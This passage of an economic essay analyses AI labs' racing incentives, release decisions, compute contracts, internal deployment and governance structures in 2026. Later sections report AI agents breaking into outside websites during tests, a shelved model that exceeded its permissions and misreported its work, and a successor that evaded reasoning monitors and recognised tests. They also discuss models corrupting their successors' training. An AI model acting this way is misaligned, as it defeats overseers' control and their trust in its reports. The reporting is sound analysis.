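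Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold marks how advanced AI can be without any risk of disaster. The threshold rises steadily as safety research improves, but more slowly than a firm can advance its AI at full speed. Once the leading firm crosses it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

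A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Suppose that developing at full speed adds 60% a year to a firm's profits and takes 40% a year from its rival's. The threshold rises half as fast as the firms can develop, and the hazard is the same at any distance above it. These invented numbers produce three ranges:

- Below a hazard of 10% a year, the firms race. If both race instead of staying at the threshold, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (60% − 40%), or 10 percentage points a year. The danger is smaller than that, so an agreement to slow down would cost both firms money and neither would keep it.
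- Between 10% and 30%, both firms would do better at the safe pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- Above 30%, permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. A firm in the lead gives up 0.5 × 60%, or 30 points of growth, by slowing to the threshold's pace. But it also removes the danger until its rival catches up, which is worth more.

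High risk can therefore restrain firms that care only about profit, but only if their capabilities aren't already well above the threshold. If they are, the leader would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it keeps racing.

In the middle range, each firm keeps to the safe pace because its rival threatens to race forever if it breaks the agreement. The threat is weaker if a breach stays hidden. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm sees its rival's AI only when the rival releases it. If a release takes a year, a firm that breaks the agreement can race for a year unnoticed. With the numbers above, it would gain a lead equal to six months of full-speed development.

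The next table uses the same numbers and assumes that firms discount future profits by 25% a year.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest delay before release at which the agreement still holds |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | It fails at any delay |
| 11% | 4 months |
| 15% | 20 months |
| 20% | 44 months |
| 30% or more | It holds at any delay |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each lab could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. That would help in the middle rows of the table but make no difference in the first or last.

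The model also assumes that AI cannot cause a disaster before release. This is doubtful, since OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare website during an internal test. If hidden AI systems are dangerous too, secret racing endangers the rival before it can respond, but it also endangers the cheater sooner, which makes cheating less attractive.

Faster news about a rival can even make the race more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms developing AI. A firm that stops can't start again, its rival learns of the stop only after a delay, and each firm fears that the other might never stop. If news travels quickly, a firm loses little by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

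In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If the model's unit of time is a year, a race would have a 63% chance of ending in disaster within a year. When news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average to reach its rival, the firms can agree to stop on the same day, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. When it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a reasonable rival would follow soon enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, even though a large improvement would help.

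### Publishing the methods

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers a much more radical kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. When findings are private, each of Gan's three labs keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger. When all findings are public, one lab's extra research moves all three forward equally, by a third as much, so that lab gains no lead. Its benefit from arriving sooner also shrinks to a third, matching its share of the danger, so it gives the two the same relative weight as they have under a common rule. The labs therefore slow to the common rule's pace, which is slower than the pace they would choose if the only change were that arriving first brought no extra reward.

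According to Gan, real releases fall short of this ideal because labs publish late, keep some research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from using what they publish. Even a six-month head start over two otherwise equal rivals would, by Gan's fitted estimate, raise a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 44%. Google DeepMind reportedly holds back some papers for that long.

Unequal resources are another obstacle. Gan assumes that labs with the same findings finish together, but a lab with twice as many chips could use a published method faster. Labs also have a reason not to go first, since a lab that publishes alone gives away its lead and gets nothing back. Gan does not claim that labs would stay open without enforcement.

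Nick Bostrom was more worried about openness. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he judged its short-term effects mostly good for society but its longer-term effects complicated. The longer-term effects may depend on whether the aim is to help people alive today or to count the wellbeing of all future generations equally. People alive today have more reason to want progress soon, because a cure that arrives in a century will be too late for them, while future generations have more reason to want a safe transition, even if it is slow.

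Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and about a developer's goals was plausibly good by either standard. He was less confident about publishing source code. He worried most that openness could intensify a race in which competitors accept more existential risk to make faster progress.

He and Gan can both be right. Partial openness helps laggards catch up but still leaves a prize for whoever finishes first, while complete and immediate openness removes that prize.

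### Two firms and three secrets

An invented example shows how the three kinds of information differ. Two firms are racing for a prize worth 10, and the loser gets nothing. A careful firm never causes a disaster. A hasty firm finishes three months sooner, but if it wins, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing, so a hasty win is worth 7 on average.

At first, each firm knows only that its rival is somewhere between a year ahead and a year behind, with every gap equally likely.

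| | Payoff from being careful | Payoff from being hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Rival is careful | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.625 × 7 = 4.4 |
| Rival is hasty | 0.375 × 10 = 3.75 | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 |

Both firms are careful at first, because three months would rarely change who wins. Then they learn that they are exactly level. If the rival is careful, a firm that hurries is now certain to win, which is worth 7, compared with 5 if it is careful too. If the rival hurries, a firm that also hurries has an even chance of winning, worth 3.5, while a careful firm gets nothing. So both firms hurry, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 30%.

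If the two firms had turned out to be more than three months apart, the laggard could not have caught up with a careful leader, so the leader would have had no reason to hurry. The gap is less than three months a quarter of the time, so publishing it raises the average risk from zero to 7.5%.

The result reverses if the firms already suspect a close race. Suppose each knows that its rival is within five months. A firm that hurries then beats a careful rival 80% of the time, which makes hurrying worth 5.6, so both firms hurry and face a 30% risk. Publishing the gap lowers the average risk to 18%, because 40% of the time the firms learn that they are too far apart for hurrying to matter. The leading labs of 2026 probably resemble this second pair. Public rankings already show them close together, so news of a close race would do little to make them hurry more.

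If one firm is six months ahead and both know it, both are careful. If the firm behind then steals the leader's methods and catches up, both hurry. But if the firms shared every discovery as they made it, hurrying would advance both firms, so neither would gain a lead. Hurrying would be worth 3.5 and being careful 5, so both would be careful.

Finally, suppose that two equally advanced firms agree to be careful. A firm that cheats unnoticed gets a payoff of 7 instead of 5. If its rival finds out in time, the rival hurries too and the cheat gets only 3.5. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than being careful once the chance of timely discovery exceeds 57%. An inspector could verify that both firms are being careful without revealing their methods or exact progress. This could slow the race without helping either firm catch up.

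### Evidence that could decide between the models

Sales figures could help show how decisive a small lead is. If a slightly higher ranking for a model moved most customers from one lab to another, learning that a rival is equally advanced would be more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large revenues, which suggests that a small lead does not yet have this effect, but sales of chatbots and coding tools may be a poor guide to a race for AI that can improve itself.

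The length of safety testing would be a more direct measure. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, a lab would shorten testing when a rival's announcement shows that the two are nearly level in a decisive race, but not when it shows a wide gap. To check this, researchers would need to know when each lab finished training a model and how long it tested the model before release. They would also have to account for the possibility that stronger models need more testing.

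The same dates would show how long labs' best models stay hidden, which determines how much an evaluator could help in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They would not show how large firms think the hazard is, and the table above is very sensitive to that number. Internal risk estimates would be more useful, particularly any that managers relied on when deciding whether to delay a model.

The most informative evidence would come from labs that could verify each other's behaviour. If they slowed down only after outside evaluators confirmed that their rivals had too, that would support the idea that hidden progress had kept them racing. If they kept racing while fully informed about each other, more transparency would be unlikely to help. Researchers would then need to find out whether the labs thought the danger was small or had decided that the prize was worth the risk.

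## When does a firm release its strongest model, and when does it hold it back?

A lab that has finished training its best model can sell it to everyone, sell it to a few chosen customers, keep it for its own staff, or put it aside. It can usually also wait a month and decide again. For a firm that cares only about profit, releasing the model today instead of in a month is worth

extra sales + what users teach the firm + customers kept from rivals − extra damages and lost trust − sales lost to copies − the value of the same computing power, and of exclusive use of the model, to the firm's own research

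The firm releases the model if the total is positive, and it counts harm to outsiders only to the extent that it expects to pay for that harm.

A firm learns a great deal from releasing a model, because users do things that no tester thinks of. OpenAI has long argued that gradual release is also safer, because it can discover its models' faults while the stakes are still low. That argument is good only for faults that a firm can fix after release.

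Delaying a release costs a firm much less if rivals can catch up only by copying its model than if they can do so through their own research. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 billion a quarter until a rival matches it. If rivals will match it in six months through their own research, a three-month delay cuts the extra sales from $10 billion to $5 billion. If they can match it only by copying its answers, which takes six months from the day it goes on sale, the delay just moves the $10 billion three months later, which costs about $250 million at an interest rate of 10% a year.

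### Contracts for $895 billion

Many of Anthropic's customers pay for each token (a small unit of text, code or image) they use, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Most of its suppliers are less flexible. Anthropic books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft an agreed minimum even if it leaves their chips idle. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a draft of its prospectus, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

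In the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion. This counts purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for computing. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* gives the amounts due by the end of 2030, from which the rest of this table follows:

| When the money is due | Amount | Average per year |
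|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the total is not firmly committed, because the contracts can be ended or depend on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. But the total leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, and more than $20 billion of AMD chips, because those deals have no fixed price.

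Several lower totals still circulate. About $450 billion covers only cloud computing agreements, while $518 billion comes from the September draft and covers six partners. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out that MarketWatch reached its estimate of up to $807 billion by adding up potential spending under different kinds of contract, before Anthropic had published a total.

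OpenAI has made spending commitments on a similar scale. CNA compares Anthropic's contracts with Stargate, a $500 billion plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but by February 2026 the company was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Without a public prospectus, outsiders can't tell how much of either figure OpenAI could cancel. Google and Meta can pay for their data centres from advertising revenue. xAI's owner, SpaceX, is now one of the companies renting data centre capacity to Anthropic, under a contract worth up to $120.5 billion that either side can end on 90 days' notice from 2027.

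### What a three-month delay costs

A firm with such bills owes the money whether or not it releases its model, so the bills themselves don't favour either choice. They matter because the firm can't cut them when its sales fall short.

Imagine a firm with Anthropic's finances. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers and another 19 cents on partner fees and marketing. Suppose a three-month delay loses the firm $5 billion of sales, slightly less than the increase in Anthropic's quarterly revenue from the second quarter to the third. The firm loses another $4 billion because some customers switch to a rival for a year.

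- sales lost: $9 billion
- partner fees and marketing saved: $1.7 billion
- computing power no longer needed to serve customers: $1.35 billion

If the firm could cancel the spare computing power, or give it to researchers who get full value from it, the delay would cost about $5.9 billion. If the chips sat idle, it would cost $7.3 billion. (This treats the whole cost of serving customers as computing, which is nearly but not exactly right.)

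A loss of $6 billion is a third of a quarter's revenue, but it would not endanger a company like Anthropic, which had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107 billion in November. It is also only about a third of a percent of the value of a firm worth $1.75 trillion, so the owners would gain from the delay if it cut the risk of a firm-destroying disaster by more than about a third of a percentage point. A lab that refuses to wait three months must therefore think that the risk is small, that waiting would barely reduce it, or that falling behind would lose it far more than $6 billion.

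The contracts exert more pressure over several years. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, then from late 2027 its computing contracts alone would cost $48 billion a year more than it took in. The company could cancel some contracts and live off its savings for a few years, but it could not afford to stop improving its products for long unless customers paid much more for the old ones.

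### A new model every few weeks

Anthropic told investors that staying at the frontier inherently involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases. The company released at least three models in September 2026: Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after the GPT-6 Astra release began.

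At that pace, testers are likely to have the next model waiting before they finish with the current one. An extra month of testing then either delays both models or leaves less time to test the second. Testers also have less time to learn from how people use a model before its successor goes on sale.

But frequent releases also make it cheaper to cancel one. A lab that releases a model every two years loses two years of sales if it shelves one, while a lab that releases one every two months can skip a bad model and sell the next. Each model may also be a smaller step beyond what testers already understand. Whether frequent releases are more dangerous therefore depends on whether the lab is willing to skip one, and labs have not been consistent about this.

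### Releases in a hurry

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Within ten days, the chatbot had threatened several users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five questions. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of rushing the model into Bing without more training.

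Microsoft replied that it could improve such a product only by letting people use it. The company did learn from the episode that long conversations made the chatbot behave strangely, but it could have learned this from a few hundred paid testers. The New York Times also reported that a Microsoft executive had told staff it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things they could fix later.

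The mistake cost Microsoft very little, but Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day that same week, after an advertisement for Google's own hurried chatbot, Bard, contained a false claim about a space telescope. Investors seem to have been less worried about the false claim than about Google having possibly fallen behind, which would have encouraged Google to hurry more.

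OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to the Washington Post, the company squeezed the safety tests into a week and invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

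A firm can face lawsuits over a hurried release long after the launch. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that it rushed GPT-4o to market to beat Google. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Even if the parents win, the managers who set the 2024 launch date will already have benefited from it.

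In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. Some had less than a week with its o3 model. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automation doesn't help, however, with a danger that nobody has thought to test for, and one person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

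That same month, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. It had also trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are valuable data but mostly measure what users enjoy, and it thought this had made the flattery worse.

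Other labs have hurried too. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, then published one the following month after researchers at rival companies complained. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities before release. Anthropic admitted in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that under time pressure it had used the model to debug the software that was testing it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with its own tests. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but with an extra month it would have had less need to take the risk.

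Also in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own rules required for a model so good at hacking. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the rules required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI chose the reading that let it release the model, so a lack of time alone doesn't explain the decision.

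These reports come from former and unnamed employees, rivals, campaigners and the companies themselves, and companies rarely publish the dates that would confirm or refute them. The reports show that several labs have hurried their testing, but not how often a longer test would have changed a decision.

### Models held back

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back because managers worried about damage to the company's reputation. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and kept it private, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI then won most of the consumer market. Nobody knows whether Claude would have done as well if Anthropic had released it first, but other companies probably didn't conclude that it was better to wait.

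In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not sell a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to large technology companies and to groups that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which it would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6.

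The restriction did no visible harm to Anthropic's business. Its revenue grew by 144% that quarter, according to Infobae, and it made its first operating profit. Demand exceeded its computing capacity, so it could fill that capacity by selling its weaker models. A large, expensive model would have used up chips that were already serving paying customers. Limited access also made the model harder to copy, and the announcement was excellent publicity.

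Commercial motives alone still don't fully explain what Anthropic did. If it had only been short of chips, it could have sold access to the highest bidders. Instead, it chose users who could repair important software and paid for much of their use. Many of them were also its biggest potential customers, so the choice was less of a sacrifice than it looks. Because safety and profit both favored this choice, the case is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if they conflicted.

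OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general sale but restricted its advanced cybersecurity abilities. In expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's risk framework. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the version on general sale refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, such as writing a program that demonstrates a security flaw, and a group of testers got access to the full abilities first. OpenAI could therefore sell the model to people who wanted it for spreadsheets and code, and gave up only some sales to security professionals.

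This works if the firm can tell which abilities are dangerous and the restrictions hold. OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model and reported that it never went beyond its authorised target in a test inspired by the break-in at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had gone beyond its target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the finished product. But in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through other companies' software, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests differ, so both results may be right, but a developer's own test is weaker evidence when the launch depends on the result.

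### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar". The company had reduced an earlier tendency to give up on difficult tasks, and had to choose between a more persistent model and one that reliably stayed within its limits.

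OpenAI announced its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes. The timing was awkward enough that a company concerned only with appearances would have preferred another week.

But OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to cancel. A business can't use an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so for these faults the safety problem was also a product problem. The company was under scrutiny for its agents' break-ins, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks. If OpenAI had released a model that had just failed its own tests, it would have handed him his best evidence. (That threat can have a perverse effect, because a company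 that fears its own test results in court may prefer to run fewer tests.)

The cancellation also cost OpenAI little. It kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after customers might have expected GPT-6.1 Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised OpenAI's sales of $10 billion a quarter by 10%, seven weeks without it cost about $500 million. According to OpenAI, the replacement scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), and OpenAI charged developers 20% less for it.

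It is less clear that seven weeks solved the problem. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, points out that the model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Leaving out obstacles is less alarming than lying about actions, but the faults are related. Without scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from a lower standard.

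OpenAI did accept some commercial cost. It tightened the default limits on cybersecurity work and admitted that this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for some legitimate tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at hacking. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

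### When the lab is its own best customer

A lab can profit from a model without selling it, by using it for its own work before or instead of releasing it. This is called internal deployment. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

Anthropic already spends most of its computing budget on training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to these uses, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7, or about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. Yet the company turned customers away for lack of capacity, presumably because it thought an extra dollar of computing was worth at least as much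 in research as in serving customers. The comparison is rough, because new customers may pay less than existing ones and a lab can't interrupt a training run every time demand rises.

Spending so much on research fits the plan for recursive self-improvement that thezvi finds in the prospectus and calls "closing the loop". A firm that expects to lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement sells today's model partly to pay for the research that leads to the next one.

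Automated research could also give a lab a reason to keep its best model from everyone else. A lab can use a model and sell it at the same time, but then rivals can use it too. Suppose that three labs are level and one has a model that speeds up research. If it sells the model, all three speed up equally and nobody gains a lead. If it keeps the model for three months, it gives up $6 billion, as in the earlier example, but pulls ahead. Gan's untested estimate of how much a head start is worth then gives the size of the final prize at which secrecy starts to pay:

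| Speed of research with the model | Lead after three months | Chance of winning the prize | Keeping the model pays if the prize is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 months | 36% | about $240 billion |
| 2 times | 3 months | 38% | about $120 billion |
| 3 times | 6 months | 44% | about $60 billion |

All these prizes are small compared with the $1.75 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic. But the table probably exaggerates the temptation, because rivals have good models of their own and might gain little from buying another firm's. OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid distillation, though a rival's programmers could still learn a lot from the product.

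Labs' behavior so far fits a milder version of this, since they use new models internally for weeks or months and then sell them. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement in the company's risk framework. The self-improvement category covers how much a model could help to improve AI. OpenAI evidently preferred selling the model to keeping it internal, or expected its rivals to have something similar soon. A lab with a much larger lead might hold its model back.

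In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued that companies would want to use their strongest models for AI research first, out of sight of customers and most regulators. One danger is that a model with hidden faults or aims could pass them on to its successors, or acquire computing power and access without permission. This would become harder to notice as models did more of the research and people understood less of it. The other danger is that a company might keep control of its models but gain enormous power over everyone else before the public knew.

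The report proposed that companies write rules about which staff and systems may use each internal model and for what, monitor the models for deception, and share some information with governments. Little public evidence existed at the time, so the report was mostly an argument about what could happen. Incidents in 2026 supported part of that argument by showing that a company can do damage with a model it never sells. During internal tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare website.

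OpenAI now describes the first danger in similar terms. In the system card that thezvi quotes, it warns that a model doing research could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about experiments, and that this might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra and similar models must pass before internal use. It later built a system called Control Room that monitors the tasks its models perform and can stop them.

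Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain said OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This implies a lower bar for models that only its staff use. A lower bar is reasonable when the risk is that a model might insult customers, since staff can tolerate insults, but much less so when the model might corrupt the training of its successor, because keeping it inside the company puts it where it could do that. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering a rule requiring people to review decisions in some of its research and development.

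## Can a company's structure and promises withstand these incentives?

A company can repeal any rule it writes for itself. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected money and competition to tempt them, so they tried to put some decisions beyond their own control. They made public promises, limited profits and set up boards that investors could not dismiss. OpenAI's arrangements are the oldest, and the company has changed most of them.

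### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In its April 2018 Charter, it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

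If two labs worked together in this way, neither would have to cut its precautions to beat the other. But the promise is hard to trigger. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, how careful the rival is and how close it is to AGI. A lab that is nearly level with its rival will usually think it can still win. Admitting that the rival will reach AGI first would also make it harder to raise money from investors.

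Dario Amodei wrote most of the Charter when he was OpenAI's vice president for research, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. He now runs Anthropic, the most obvious candidate for the help OpenAI promised. OpenAI has shown no public sign of ever considering acting on the promise, even when Anthropic's models ranked above its own. This doesn't break the promise, since nobody has shown that any lab is within two years of AGI. But the promise never had legal force, and no outsider can make OpenAI keep it.

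### The limit on profits

By 2019, OpenAI needed more money than donors would give. It set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $1 billion could receive at most $100 billion, and the nonprofit would get whatever was left after all investors had reached their caps.

OpenAI wanted to prevent a few investors from owning most of the wealth that AGI might create. A cap can also make investors less willing to gamble. Suppose they can choose between a plan that returns 50 times their money for certain and a plan with a 20% chance of returning 400 times and an 80% chance of returning nothing. On average, the risky plan pays:

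- without a cap: 0.2 × 400 = 80 times their money
- with a cap of 100: 0.2 × 100 = 20 times their money

The cap makes the safe plan the better choice only for investors who expect to reach it. Someone hoping for five times their money will want sales to grow as quickly as an investor in any other company would.

The cap became costly when OpenAI needed tens of billions of dollars. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. SoftBank could cut a planned investment of $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Sam Altman told staff in May 2025 that OpenAI was removing the cap because of competition. It had made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, he said, but no longer did now that there were many good AGI companies.

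Under the October 2025 conversion, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Whether the foundation got a good deal depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose that all the old limits on payouts added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure. Leaving out the warrant and any later dilution, the foundation's share would be worth:

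| Value of OpenAI | Under the cap | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.25 trillion (its valuation in November 2026) | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI becomes a large but otherwise ordinary company, but much worse if AI makes OpenAI far richer than any company in history. The cap on investors' returns was meant for that second outcome.

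### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the company's managers and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. On 17 November 2023, it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Time reports that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, then pressured the board. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

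The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for them. If the staff had left, the board would have controlled a lab with almost no researchers, while those researchers built the same AI at Microsoft, where no such board could stop them. The employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

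The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can choose safety over profit. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal found that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained little at the time, which made it easy for staff to side with Altman. A board that published evidence of an imminent danger might do better.

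### What the foundation still controls

OpenAI proposed in December 2024 that its nonprofit give up control of the company, then dropped this part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the final agreements, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In decisions about safety and security, the directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation's board can require more safeguards or stop a release.

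These powers are substantial, and the attorneys general can require OpenAI to respect them. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the conversion, so in most disputes they would have had to overrule their own decisions. The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a release that managers wanted.

OpenAI might also ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. One critic told Fortune (2026) that this wouldn't surprise him if the structure made it hard to list the shares at a reasonable valuation. This is speculation, but OpenAI removed the profit cap under similar pressure.

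### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its directors must weigh its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon business opportunities because of this purpose.

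OpenAI has the same legal form as Anthropic and a foundation as well, so Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* seems wrong to call this duty a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation. The form is also weak on its own. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, so somebody harmed by an AI model cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The duty therefore protects managers who want to be careful from shareholders who object, but it does little to make other managers careful.

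Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to help it withstand these incentives. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its board. In its 2026 listing, Anthropic added a special share for its seven co-founders that carries 50.1% of the ordinary votes. The Trust's share and the founders' share carry different powers, so their percentages can't be added together.

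| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing most of the directors | The trust, through its one Class T share |
| Electing the other directors, and most shareholder votes | The founders, through their one Class F share |
| Appointing and dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Training, releasing and pricing models | Executives and staff, under the board's supervision |
| Overruling the trust | The founders and employees together, in thezvi's reading |

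If the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release and Amodei disagrees, they can't block the release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus denies them authority over strategy and daily management. But they can replace the directors they elected, and a new majority could dismiss Amodei or order him to wait. The founders' 50.1% does not count in elections for the trust's seats.

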